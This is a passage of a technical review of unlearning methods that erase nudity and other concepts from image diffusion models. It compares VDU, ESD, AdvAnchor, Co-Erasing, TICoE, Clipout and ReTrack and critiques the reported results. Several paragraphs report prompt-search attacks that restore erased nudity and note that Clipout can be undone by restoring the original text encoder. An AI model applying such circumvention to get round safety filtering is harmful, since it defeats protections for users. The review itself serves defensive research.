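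$$P(\theta\,|\,F, R) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(R\,|\,\theta)\,P(F\,|\,\theta).$$

Dividing by the last factor gives the distribution that training without the forget set would have produced:

$$P(\theta\,|\,R) \;\propto\; P(\theta\,|\,F, R) \,/\, P(F\,|\,\theta)$$

The numerator describes the current model, and the denominator requires only the forget set. The retained data no longer appears as a separate term, so in principle the provider doesn't need it.

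Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a neural network. VDU looks for a simpler distribution $Q$ that is as close to it as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Up to a constant, that divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,\log P(F\,|\,\theta) \;+\; \text{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, P(\theta\,|\,F, R)\big).$$

Minimising the first part makes the forget set less likely, and minimising the second keeps the weights close to where the original training put them. Panda and colleagues then replace the likelihood with noise-prediction errors and assume that every weight follows its own Gaussian distribution, with the same variance before and after unlearning. The result is VDU's loss:

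$$L_{\text{VDU}} = -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_t\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^-,t)\|^2\big] \;+\; \gamma\sum_i \frac{(\theta_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

The first term is gradient ascent, with a fixed factor $a_t$ for each noise level. The second, an anchor, pulls each weight $\theta_i$ towards $\mu_i$, the weight's average over several trained copies of the model, and pulls harder when the variance $\sigma_i^2$ between the copies is small. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

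In the toy model, the loss is lowest when each weight has fallen by $\sigma_i^2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. With equal variances, the weights for nudity, women and forests all fall by the same amount, so the anchor limits the fall but doesn't protect any kind of content more than another. Unequal variances could protect safe content better. The original training data contains many clothed women, so the weight for women should vary little between training runs. If its variance were a tenth of that for nudity, it would fall by only a tenth as much. The anchor can therefore carry some information about the retained data even when the provider no longer has it. However, a real network has no single weight for women, so this can hold only loosely.

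VDU pushes down a lower bound on the log-likelihood, given by the noise-prediction error. Panda and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this derivation, since the bound can fall a long way without the likelihood falling at all. They argue that the bound is tight for a well-trained model, but unlearning deliberately makes the model worse at the images it is meant to forget. Gradient ascent, NPO and DUO have the same gap, so evidence that any of these methods makes unsafe images less likely has to come from the generated images.

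The anchor doesn't guarantee a stopping point in a real network either. It grows with the square of the change in the weights, but in a network with several layers the predictions can grow faster than the weights, so the squared error can outgrow the anchor.

### How VDU compares with training on retained images

In their main experiments, Panda and colleagues remove one class from small diffusion models that take no prompts. The table gives results for two of the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10 and for one class from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each cell shows the percentage fall in the number of generated images of the unwanted class, then the FID between the other generated images and the retained training images. The original models had an FID of 7.96 on CIFAR-10 and 5.12 on MNIST.

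| Method | Automobile | Ship | Digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on retained images | 88.01 / 9.02 | 92.86 / 10.74 | 90.07 / 5.90 |
| VDU | 60.87 / 30.86 | 71.63 / 24.46 | 75.06 / 14.43 |
| Selective Amnesia | 2.25 / 92.89 | 85.02 / 249.89 | 15.01 / 301.26 |
| SalUn | 12.01 / 66.47 | 55.13 / 75.48 | 45.28 / 68.75 |
| ESD | 8.97 / 73.48 | 58.27 / 77.12 | 56.66 / 66.15 |

VDU produces much better images than the three methods below it, but Panda and colleagues ran those methods without any loss terms that used retained images. Selective Amnesia, from 2023, also penalises changes to weights in proportion to their importance, and it normally rehearses the other classes with model-generated images. SalUn, from 2024, alters the most influential weights and assumes access to the whole training set. In this comparison, Selective Amnesia could judge importance only from the forget set, so its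 penalty no longer protected the weights that matter for everything else. The results show how heavily these methods depend on retained images, but they are weak evidence of how well the methods work as designed.

The top row is more useful to a provider. One further pass of ordinary training over the retained images removed more of the unwanted class than VDU and left much better pictures. Panda and colleagues conclude that special unlearning methods are worth using only when retained images are unavailable. That seems too strong as a general claim, because Shi and colleagues say that further training on the remaining data often fails to remove individual images, even after many steps, since it rarely touches the region around them. Removing a CIFAR-10 class leaves out a tenth of the data, which is a much larger change than removing individual images.

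Even a few retained images help. Panda and colleagues trained the unlearned models for one pass on 50 retained images per class. For automobiles, VDU's forgetting rose to 73 per cent and its FID fell to 22.0. For the digit 1, the figures were 89 per cent and 7.5. With nine other classes, that is 450 images, which the provider could download in a few minutes. However, CIFAR-10's retained images come from the model's own training data and cover everything else it can produce, while 450 photographs would cover very little of what Stable Diffusion can generate.

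Tests on the celebrity portraits in CelebA come closer to the problem of nudity, because Panda and colleagues tried to remove hats, eyeglasses and fringes, which always appear together with a face. VDU reduced them by 44, 58 and 47 per cent, and the FID rose from 17.8 to between 23 and 27. The faces evidently stayed fairly intact, but roughly half of the unwanted content remained. SalUn and ESD removed 89 and 90 per cent of the eyeglasses, but with an FID above 270, which suggests they removed the faces as well. Further training on retained portraits removed 87 per cent of the eyeglasses with an FID of 10.4.

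### Choosing when to stop

VDU's results depend heavily on how long training lasts, even with the anchor. The table gives the same two measures after each pass over the forget set. The fish images come from tinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Passes | Digit 1 | Automobile | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 / 14 | 27 / 27 | 33 / 19 |
| 2 | 87 / 34 | 44 / 30 | 59 / 30 |
| 3 | 98 / 56 | 51 / 30 | 60 / 38 |
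| 4 | 99.6 / 106 | 61 / 31 | 60 / 53 |
| 5 | 100 / 219 | 69 / 57 | 61 / 71 |

For the digit 1, forgetting rose from 75 to 100 per cent while the FID rose from 14 to 219. By then the model could hardly draw the other digits either. For fish, passes after the second damaged the pictures and removed almost nothing more. The main results come from one pass for MNIST, four for CIFAR-10 and two for tinyImageNet, in each case before the pictures deteriorated badly.

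The window is also short. MNIST has 6,742 training images of the digit 1, so if the forget set included all of them, one pass took 53 steps at the paper's batch size of 128. The provider's 200 images would take only two steps per pass, so the provider couldn't rely on the paper's number of passes. The FID used to detect the damage compares the model's pictures with retained images, which the provider doesn't have. The provider could compare them with pictures from the original model instead, since the question is how much the model has changed.

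The case for the anchor is weaker than the derivation suggests. Removing it by setting $\gamma$ to zero, which leaves only gradient ascent, nearly doubled the FID on CIFAR-10 ships, from 24.5 with $\gamma = 0.1$ to 45.7, with almost no change in forgetting. But removing it slightly lowered the FID on the digit 1, from 14.4 to 13.7, and on butcher shops, a tinyImageNet class, from 27.8 to 25.7. For the digit 1 and butcher shops, stopping after one or two passes seems to have done more than the anchor to limit the damage to image quality. Panda and colleagues show sample images that look much worse without the anchor, for MNIST as well as CIFAR-10, but the MNIST FID doesn't reflect this. Even without the anchor, gradient ascent had a much lower FID on ships and the digit 1 than any of the stripped-down methods.

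The butcher shop results are especially noisy. The forgetting score comes from 5,000 generated images, and a model that produced all 200 classes equally often would generate only 25 images of butcher shops. One image more or less would change the score by 4 percentage points.

### Whether the anchor needs several models

Shi and colleagues left VDU out of their comparisons because its anchor requires several models trained independently on the same data. Someone who downloaded a generator won't have these models, and even a provider that trained its own is unlikely to have trained it five times.

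Panda and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested VDU with copies of the model saved late in a single training run. With four such copies, the forgetting scores were 2 to 5 percentage points lower than with four independent runs, and the FID differed by at most 1.5. Two copies worked about as well as four. Copies saved from a single run are much easier to obtain than independently trained ones, so the objection doesn't rule out VDU for a provider that trained its own model.

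The method worked even with two copies, which give only a very rough estimate of how much a weight varies. These results therefore don't show that the variances are accurate, and perhaps any mild pull towards the original weights would work. Averaging the copies weight by weight also may not give a working model if the runs are truly independent, because networks that start from different random weights can learn the same feature in different neurons. For CIFAR-10 and tinyImageNet, Panda and colleagues avoided much of this problem by starting from a public model and training it further.

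Someone with only one copy of a model could fall back on using its weights as $\mu_i$ and giving every weight the same variance. This would still limit how far the weights move, but it would remove the unequal variances, which are the only part of VDU that could protect some content more than other content.

Panda and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style and cars from Stable Diffusion, using four publicly released versions, 1.1 to 1.4, and 650 generated images for each target. They then used CLIP scores to measure how well new pictures matched prompts asking for the removed style or object. The score for "a barn on a quiet farm in the style of Van Gogh" fell from 0.36 to 0.26, and the score for a car in the mountains fell from 0.30 to 0.21. Forgetting should lower the score, but a ruined picture would score lower too. Panda and colleagues acknowledge some loss of image quality and attribute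 it to features that the unwanted and retained images share. They give no score for unrelated prompts, so the test can't show whether the model could still generate barns.

### Setting a threshold in advance

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, deal with the stopping problem directly. Instead of choosing a weight for the forgetting term, the provider decides how much forgetting is enough. One of their three formulations suits a forget set of images. With $q$ for the original model's distribution, $p$ for the new one's and $q_i$ for the $i$-th thing to forget, it solves

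$$\min_p\; \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p) \geq b_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The new model should stay as close as possible to the original while being at least $b_i$ away from each unwanted distribution. In a diffusion model, noise-prediction errors can stand in for both divergences. Writing $L_R$ for the error on samples to keep and $L_i$ for the error on the $i$-th unwanted image, training alternates between lowering

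$$L_R - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(L_i - b_i)$$

and updating each multiplier by

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i - \eta\,(L_i - b_i)\big).$$

While an image's error is below its threshold, the image's multiplier grows, which strengthens gradient ascent on that image. Once the error passes the threshold, the multiplier shrinks, possibly to zero. NPO's weight also falls as the error rises, but it never increases when an image is hard to forget.

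Khalafi and colleagues tested this by removing three portraits from a model trained on CelebA-HQ. They compared adaptive multipliers with a single fixed weight for all three portraits. At the same level of forgetting, judged by whichever portrait the model still reproduced best, the adaptive multipliers changed the model's other pictures less. The fixed weight had to be high enough to remove the hardest portrait, so it suppressed the easier ones more than necessary.

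The method still requires samples of what the model should keep, which $L_R$ uses, so it isn't fully forget-only. The original model can generate these samples, but some of them will be unsafe. The other two formulations use a diffusion model of the unwanted content instead of example images. In the text-to-image experiments, this model is the original generator prompted with the concept's name. One of these two formulations, which directly limits the likelihood of unwanted content, sometimes diverged on Stable Diffusion, and Khalafi and colleagues plotted only the runs that converged.

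The rule for the multipliers, by contrast, needs only the unsafe images and their current errors. A provider could combine it with VDU's anchor in place of $L_R$, although Khalafi and colleagues didn't try this. The provider would still have to find a suitable threshold, since a given rise in error doesn't correspond to a particular share of nude images in the output. Removing three portraits is also easier than removing a concept. With 200 reported images of nudity, the provider could train on 150 and check the error on the other 50. If the error rose only on the 150, the model would be forgetting those images and would probably still produce new ones like them.

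## Giving the model something else to predict

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because it only moves the model away from its old predictions. A replacement target gives the model a new prediction to make. With $\hat\epsilon$ for the target and $c$ for the prompt, the loss on a noisy image is usually

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon\|^2.$$

This loss can't fall below zero, and the steps shrink as the model gets closer to the target. At the step size where gradient ascent doubled the model's error every 35 steps, training towards a target halves the remaining distance in about the same number of steps.

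Unlike a safe counterpart, which is an image, a replacement target is a prediction or an embedding. The reference model can usually compute it during training, so the provider doesn't have to edit 200 pictures and check the results. But nobody can tell from a grid of predicted noise values whether the woman and the forest are still there. Having a minimum also doesn't make a loss safe to minimise, because training towards a bad prediction will reliably produce a bad model.

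### Steering away from a word

ESD, from 2023, computes its target from the concept's name. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes, the reference model predicts the noise in the same picture twice, once with the name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The target starts from the prediction for the empty prompt and moves away from the prediction for the name:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

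This is the classifier-free guidance formula with a negative strength, $s=-\eta$. Suppose the reference model predicts 0.2 for one value with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "nudity". The target is then $-0.1$ for $\eta=1$ and $-0.7$ for $\eta=3$. Because ESD trains this correction into the weights, users can't omit it the way they can omit a negative prompt.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, give the goal behind the formula. The new model should produce each image with probability

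$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}},$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}(c\,|\,x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the concept. Take two images that were equally likely before, one showing nudity with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.01. With $\eta=1$, the first becomes 90 times less likely than the second. To get from this goal to the target, take logarithms and then gradients with respect to the image. Bayes' rule turns the gradient of $\log P(c\,|\,x)$ into the gradient of $\log P(x\,|\,c)$ minus that of $\log P(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is a negative multiple of such a gradient, so substituting the predictions gives ESD's formula.

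ESD needs the concept's name and the original model but no example images, because the model generates its own partly denoised pictures to train on. Its weakness is that the target points away from nudity without specifying what should appear instead. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to turn the unwanted concept into something completely unrelated and also disturbs other concepts. SDD removes the negative guidance by setting $\eta$ to zero, so the target is the prediction for an empty prompt. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024), by SDD's developers, reports that SDD removed significantly more nudity than ESD when both trained only the cross-attention layers. The paper suggests that negative guidance makes a poor target for something as widespread as nudity.

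ESD is old for this field, but researchers still use it as a baseline. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) trains it for 200 steps per concept, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts ESD's loss to flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.

### Choosing a nearby target

Another method from 2023, concept ablation, replaces the unwanted concept with a broader one, so "a Van Gogh painting" becomes "a painting". Researchers call the replacement an anchor. In *AdvAnchor*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied which anchors work best. They asked ChatGPT for several replacements for each style or object, including the closest type, the parent category and the least similar type, and trained a model on each.

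Anchors closer to the unwanted concept usually did less damage to other concepts. Adding the same long sentence to both prompts also usually reduced the damage, as expected from the toy model. The sentences that worked best described what the anchor and the unwanted concept have in common and left out the unwanted concept's defining features, so each was in effect a text version of a safe counterpart.

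AdvAnchor searches for an anchor like this automatically. It starts from the embedding $e$ of the unwanted name and adds a small vector $\delta$, chosen so that the reference model's prediction for $e+\delta$ differs as much as possible in direction from its prediction for $e$. The search stops when the cosine similarity reaches zero or after 30 steps. Training then minimises

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,e+\delta)\| + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,\varnothing)\|,$$

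where the second term keeps predictions for the empty prompt unchanged. The method needs a name, the original model and some pictures to add noise to. One version compares the whole predictions. The other first subtracts the prediction for the empty prompt, so that it compares only what the words contribute.

Zhao and colleagues tested several targets under the same conditions, removing nine artistic styles and nine kinds of object one at a time. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed concept and the concepts that should remain.

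| Target | Removed style (%) | Other styles (%) | Removed object (%) | Other objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.2 | 99.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Empty prompt (SDD) | 14.2 | 93.6 | 20.0 | 83.4 |
| Empty prompt, pushed away from the name (ESD) | 2.8 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 81.0 |
| Broader concept (concept ablation) | 20.9 | 94.2 | 16.8 | 82.5 |
| AdvAnchor, whole predictions | 4.2 | 94.1 | 3.1 | 85.7 |
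| AdvAnchor, contribution of the words | 10.2 | 95.8 | 18.3 | 82.9 |

ESD's push away from the name removes more of the concept than the empty prompt does, but performance on other styles drops by 6.5 percentage points. The whole-prediction version of AdvAnchor appears to avoid this trade-off, but its target may not be a sensible picture. Most of what a diffusion model predicts is noise, which doesn't depend on the prompt, so the predictions for any two prompts are usually almost parallel. To make them perpendicular, the search has to find an embedding for which the model gets the noise badly wrong. After training with this version, the FID between the old and new pictures for the removed style was 417, against 310 for ESD and 280 for the other version of AdvAnchor. Zhao and colleagues count a larger distance as better forgetting, but ruined pictures would also increase the distance.

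In the nudity experiment, the original model produced 815 images with exposed body parts from a set of risky prompts. The whole-prediction version cut this to 126 on average, and the other version to 199. Zhao and colleagues tested what the model could still draw using prompts from ImageNet, whose categories are mostly animals and objects, so the test barely measures whether it can still draw people.

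### Noise and neighbouring images as targets

With EraseDiff, Wu, Le and colleagues (*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, 2025) train the model to respond to an unwanted class either as it would to a different class or with random values between 0 and 1. They treat the choice between these targets as secondary.

The model can't predict values that change randomly at every step, so it does best by predicting their average, 0.5, everywhere. This leaves a squared error of $\tfrac1{12}$ per value, so the loss still has a lower limit, which is above zero. A model that predicts 0.5 everywhere removes none of the actual noise, so generation should end in noise instead of a picture.

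EraseDiff also needs a retain set, and most of the method is about balancing the two aims. Let $L_R$ be the loss on the retain set, and let $g$ be how far the forgetting loss lies above the lowest value that a few trial steps can reach. Each update follows

$$\nabla L_R + \lambda\nabla g, \qquad \lambda=\max\!\Big(0,\;\eta-\frac{\nabla g\cdot\nabla L_R}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets how much forgetting each step must achieve. If training on the retain set would undo some of the forgetting, $\lambda$ grows just enough for the combined step to lower $g$ anyway. Forgetting therefore takes priority, whereas the method that Lee and colleagues used for faces removes the conflicting part from the forgetting step.

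When Wu and colleagues removed aeroplanes from a CIFAR-10 model, the rate at which a classifier recognised them fell from 97 to 22 per cent with the noise target and to 24 per cent with another class as the target. The FID for the other classes improved slightly, from 9.6 to 7.6 and 8.7 respectively, although the pictures became less varied. Shi and colleagues had much worse results when they used the noise target to remove single images. The FID rose from 18 to 113 on CelebA-HQ and from 5 to 29 on CIFAR-10.

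A likely reason is that Wu and colleagues' model takes a class label, so it can learn to produce noise for "aeroplane" without changing what it produces for other labels. Shi and colleagues' models take no label or prompt, so they have to recognise the unwanted image from the noisy picture itself. At high noise levels it looks like every other picture, so the damage spreads to other images. The same difference may explain why ordinary training on retained images removed most of an unwanted class in the VDU experiments but left Wu and colleagues' aeroplanes at 96 per cent. The VDU models had no labels, whereas training on cats and ships never uses the label "aeroplane".

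To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, Wu and colleagues generated about 400 images from four words such as "naked" and used the prediction for "a photo of pokemon" as the target. This left less nudity than ESD did, with a slightly worse FID (17.0 against 15.8). The choice of target mattered in at least one case. When a random class replaced the tench, some pictures still resembled the fish, and Wu and colleagues suggest that replacing it with a dog would remove it better.

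ReTrack, Shi and colleagues' own method, takes its targets from real images. For each image to forget, it finds the ten most similar images in the retain set, by squared pixel distance. It adds noise to the unwanted image and then trains the model as if the result had come from one of these neighbours. The target $\hat\epsilon_a$ has the same formula as for edited faces, with a neighbour $a$ in place of the edited picture. With $x_t^-$ for the noisy unwanted image, the loss averages over the neighbours:

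$$\mathbb{E}\sum_a w_a\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^-,t)-\hat\epsilon_a\|^2, \qquad w_a\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x_t^- - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\Big)$$

The weights add up to one and measure how likely each neighbour is to have produced the noisy picture. If the sum covered the whole retain set, the ideal solution would be the same as for ordinary training on that set, but ReTrack always starts near the unwanted image. Using only the nearest images loses little because the weights fall quickly with distance. If the noise variance is 0.5 and one neighbour is closer than another by 10 units of squared distance, the closer one gets about 22,000 times as much weight. In Shi and colleagues' tests, one neighbour worked almost as well as a thousand.

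On CelebA-HQ, ReTrack cut the copy detector's similarity score for the removed portrait from 0.88 to 0.41, while the FID rose only from 18.0 to 21.3. The realistic targets alone didn't protect the rest of the model, so ReTrack also includes ordinary training on the retain set. Without that training, the FID in a test on handwritten digits was 14.2 instead of 2.1.

ReTrack therefore needs a forget set and a retain set, but not a name for what it removes. The model can generate the retain set. For Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues generated 128 images from a prompt, put those that resembled a memorised training picture in the forget set and used the rest as the retain set. Removing nudity would be harder because pixel distance mostly reflects colour and layout. The retain image nearest to a picture of a nude woman in a forest might show something the colour of skin, or another nude woman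 if any slipped into the retain set. Shi and colleagues tested only the removal of particular images and of T-shirts mixed in with digits.

### Adding unsafe images to the word

A word may not fully describe unsafe content. Li, Xu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion could produce nudity from innocent words such as "birth". Their method, Co-Erasing, keeps ESD's target but describes the concept with images as well as a word. For nudity, it generates 200 pictures from the prompt "a photo of nudity", which takes about three minutes. An image encoder turns each picture into vectors, and extra attention layers feed them to the network alongside the text during training. The provider then removes these layers.

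Since the pictures also contain harmless content, Co-Erasing refines them using the word. If $Q$ holds the image's vectors and $K$ the word's, each of dimension $d$, the refined description is

$$\text{softmax}\!\big(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}\big)\,K.$$

The result is a weighted mixture of the word's own vectors, and the image only sets the weights. Refined images therefore still depend on the name. In the ablation for nudity, only the version with unrefined images and no word trains without text:

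| Description of nudity | Risky prompts that produced nudity (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 20.4 | 17.3 |
| Ten words | 3.4 | 17.8 |
| Images only | 5.1 | 25.8 |
| Refined images only | 4.2 | 24.6 |
| One word and images | 4.3 | 23.0 |
| One word and refined images | 0.85 | 18.8 |

Images alone removed more nudity than one word did, but they did much more damage to ordinary pictures. The same happened with Van Gogh's style, parachutes, churches and tench, where using unrefined images without the word raised the FID by 7 to 14 points compared with using the word alone. This is expected from the argument about ambiguity, since the target moves away from everything in the image.

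The case for adding images to words is weaker. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that adding more words soon stops helping and damages the model, but in their figures ten words did slightly better than one word with unrefined images and raised the FID by only half a point. Images help only after the full method uses the word to filter them. An attack that searches for prompts to bring nudity back succeeded for 76 per cent of test prompts with one word, 30 per cent with ten and 17 per cent with the full method.

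The images also work better if the model itself generated them. With real pornographic photographs, the full method left nudity in 14.4 per cent of cases and the FID rose to 23.9. The provider's 200 reported images came from its own generator, so they should work better than real photographs.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, measured how Co-Erasing affects harmless objects that look or behave like the unwanted one. Before guns were removed, a classifier recognised cameras in 93 per cent of the pictures that should have shown one, and phones in 98 per cent. After Co-Erasing removed guns, those figures fell to 40 and 53 per cent. With ESD, which uses no images, they fell to 68 and 80 per cent.

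Their own method, TICoE, also uses ESD's target with both words and images. A language model writes a set of prompts for the concept, and each training step uses a random weighted average of their embeddings, $e_c=\sum_i w_i e_i$, with positive weights that add up to one. The 200 generated images serve as the noisy pictures on which the model makes its predictions, not as a definition of the concept. A small network first combines the images' features at three sizes. TICoE kept cameras at 92 per cent and phones at 96. The attack succeeded for 2 per cent of gun prompts, compared with 10 per cent for Co-Erasing and 20 per cent for ESD.

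Most of the improvement in forgetting seems to come from the prompts. Without the set of prompts, the attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time, and without the multi-size image processing, 16 per cent. The version without this processing probably still trained on the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the images' contribution. Preservation depends heavily on tuning. With 100 images instead of 200, the share of recognisable related objects fell from 92 to 75 per cent. For nudity, the count of exposed body parts includes feet, armpits and bellies, so a model could improve its score by no longer drawing bare feet.

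### Negative samples made from a prompt

*Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples* (Liu and Mu, 2025) presents a method called Clipout. Its negative samples are damaged copies of one prompt's embedding. Clipout uses no images, so it can't learn from a provider's unsafe images, even though the title suggests it could.

Clipout changes only the text encoder. It encodes a prompt that names the concept, such as "a photo of sks person", as a vector $z$. It then makes $N$ copies and sets randomly chosen entries in each to zero, which is the same as multiplying by masks $m_i$ of zeros and ones. The loss is

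$$\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\text{sim}(z\odot m_i,\;z\odot m_j)}{\tau}\Big)-\frac1\tau,$$

where sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to it. Contrastive learning normally pulls together different versions of the same thing and pushes different things apart. Clipout pushes apart versions of the same thing, so that the embedding no longer holds together as a description of the concept. It provides no replacement, but its loss still has a lower limit because the similarities do.

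Liu and Mu explain the method with two properties of a good encoder. *Alignment* means that inputs with the same meaning get nearby vectors. *Uniformity* means that the vectors for all inputs spread evenly over a sphere, which preserves as much information as possible. For vectors of length one, the cosine is 1 minus half the squared distance, so lowering the similarity between the copies worsens alignment for the target. Training can at best make the copies perpendicular, because the inner product of two masked copies of $z$ is the sum of $z_k^2$ over the entries that both keep, which is never negative. Liu and Mu are therefore wrong to conclude that the copies tend to end up pointing in opposite directions. For example, if $z=(3,1,2,2)$, one copy keeps the first two entries, and another keeps the first and third, their cosine is $9/\sqrt{130}$, or about 0.79.

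The argument that other concepts survive relies on a proof that assumes nearly all of its conclusion. Liu and Mu prove that the encoder's vectors are uniformly spread if their entries are independent and if, for every mask that keeps at least two entries, the kept entries are uniformly spread after rescaling. Clipout trains on copies of a single prompt's vector, so nothing in the loss makes the vectors for other prompts spread uniformly.

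Support for Clipout has to come from experiments instead. Liu and Mu taught Stable Diffusion particular people from VGGFace2, a set of face photographs, under the made-up name "sks", and then removed them. When the model had learned the person through textual inversion, which adds a new word to its vocabulary, Clipout lowered the CLIP score for "sks person" from about 25.9 to 19.94, while ESD lowered it to 23.21. The score for "male person" hardly changed with Clipout (26.06).

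Clipout's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it forgot the identity better. A face detector found no face in 80 per cent of Clipout's "sks person" pictures, compared with 11 per cent of ESD's. Similarity to the real person's face was almost the same (0.13 for Clipout and 0.16 for ESD). ESD mostly drew somebody else, while Clipout mostly stopped drawing a face. Either method works for someone who wants their likeness removed, but Clipout loses more of the picture when the unwanted word appears in an otherwise harmless prompt.

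Changing only the encoder also makes the protection easy to undo when the model is openly available. Stable Diffusion uses a public CLIP encoder, so a user could swap the original back in. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) has the same weakness, though it learns from a few real images of the concept. It adjusts the text encoder to raise the model's error on those images and stops before the changes become too large.

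### Content without a name

ESD, AdvAnchor, TICoE and Clipout all need text that refers to the unsafe content. This text is easy to supply for reported nudity, since the provider can type "nudity" even if the original prompts are lost. It is harder to supply for a private person's face or a flag that the model sometimes draws wrongly.

ReTrack is the best-tested option for such cases, if the retain set contains suitable neighbours. For a face, almost any other portrait will do. EraseDiff's noise target doesn't require a name either, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that it damages a model when no label confines the change. Co-Erasing could run on unrefined images alone, with the reduced image quality shown above. But its test images were generated from the concept's name, so the experiments don't show how well it would work for something the model can't name.

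The provider could also create a name by learning an embedding from the unsafe images, as Shin and colleagues did, and using it in place of $c$ in ESD's formula. According to Wu and colleagues, Human Feedback Inversion works similarly: people flag harmful images, the method learns artificial words from them, and the model is then trained to stop responding to those words.

A vector learned from images is ambiguous if the images are. If all 200 reported pictures show a naked woman, the vector can represent women as much as nudity. The word "nudity" is less ambiguous because the model learned it from captions for many other pictures, including pictures of clothed people whose captions didn't use the word. A concept's name therefore provides some of the information that a safe counterpart would.

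The provider may be able to name what should remain even if it has no name for the unsafe content. It could use the reference model's prediction for "a person" as the target for the learned vector, as concept ablation does with ordinary words. For a private face, this would train the model to draw somebody else. For nudity, "a clothed person" would be a better target, since the original model may draw "a person" unclothed when the noisy picture already shows a naked body.

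## Subtracting unsafe examples from everything the model can produce

A provider can separate the nudity from the person by using the rest of the model's output, which includes many people without nudity. An unsafe image alone isn't enough. If the provider knew how often each kind of content appears in all images and in unsafe ones, it could subtract to find how often that content appears in safe ones, without pairing or even sorting any images.

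Suppose a share $\pi$ of all images is unsafe. Every image is either safe or unsafe, so the distribution of all images is a mixture of the two:

$$p_{\text{all}} = \pi\,p_{\text{unsafe}} + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{safe}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{p_{\text{all}} - \pi\,p_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\pi}$$

If beaches appear in 20 per cent of all images and 50 per cent of unsafe ones, and 10 per cent of images are unsafe, then beaches make up $(0.20 - 0.1 \times 0.50)/0.9$, or 16.7 per cent, of the safe images. The subtraction keeps most beach images even though beaches are heavily over-represented in the unsafe set. The table gives the same calculation for people and nudity, and for two wrong estimates of $\pi$.

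| Content | All images (%) | Unsafe images (%) | Safe images if $\pi = 0.05$ (%) | Safe images if $\pi = 0.1$, the true value (%) | Safe images if $\pi = 0.3$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 20 | 50 | 18.4 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Person | 40 | 100 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| Nudity | 10 | 100 | 5.3 | 0 | −28.6 |

With the true value, nudity disappears and a third of the images still show a person. An estimate that is too low leaves some nudity, while one that is too high removes more than half of the beaches and people and gives nudity an impossible negative share.

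The negative share at least shows that $\pi$ was set too high, because $\pi$ can't be larger than a content's share of all images divided by its share of unsafe images. That ratio is 0.4 for beaches and people but 0.1 for nudity. A provider could also estimate $\pi$ by checking a random sample by hand. If 10 of 1,000 pictures sampled from last month's output were unsafe, $\pi$ would be about 0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.005 to 0.018.

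Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, studied what a generator can do when the difference is negative. Their method aims for $(1+\alpha)\,p^+ - \alpha\,p^-$, which is the same subtraction if $p^+$ covers all images, $p^-$ covers the unsafe ones and $\alpha = \pi/(1-\pi)$. They prove, under technical assumptions, that the generator never enters the region where this difference is negative. It also misses a buffer of wanted images next to that region, and the buffer's total probability equals the size of the negative part. With $\pi$ wrongly set to 0.3, such a generator would produce no nudity but would also lose the roughly 22 per cent of safe images that are nearest to nudity, perhaps starting with swimwear.

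The unsafe examples also have to represent the whole unsafe class. If half of the unsafe images are set on beaches but users reported only the indoor ones, the subtraction leaves in all the beach nudity, which makes up 5.6 per cent of the result. It also subtracts twice as much indoor nudity as the model produces. The provider's 200 reported images are unlikely to be a random sample, because people report the images that bother them.

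In a text-to-image model, each prompt has its own mixture of safe and unsafe images. The unsafe fraction $\pi$ might be 0.05 for "people at the beach" and 0.98 for "nudity". At 0.98, the subtraction requires dividing by $1-\pi = 0.02$, which multiplies any error in the estimates by 50. The subtraction therefore works best for prompts that only occasionally produce unsafe images.

### Training on an unsorted mixture

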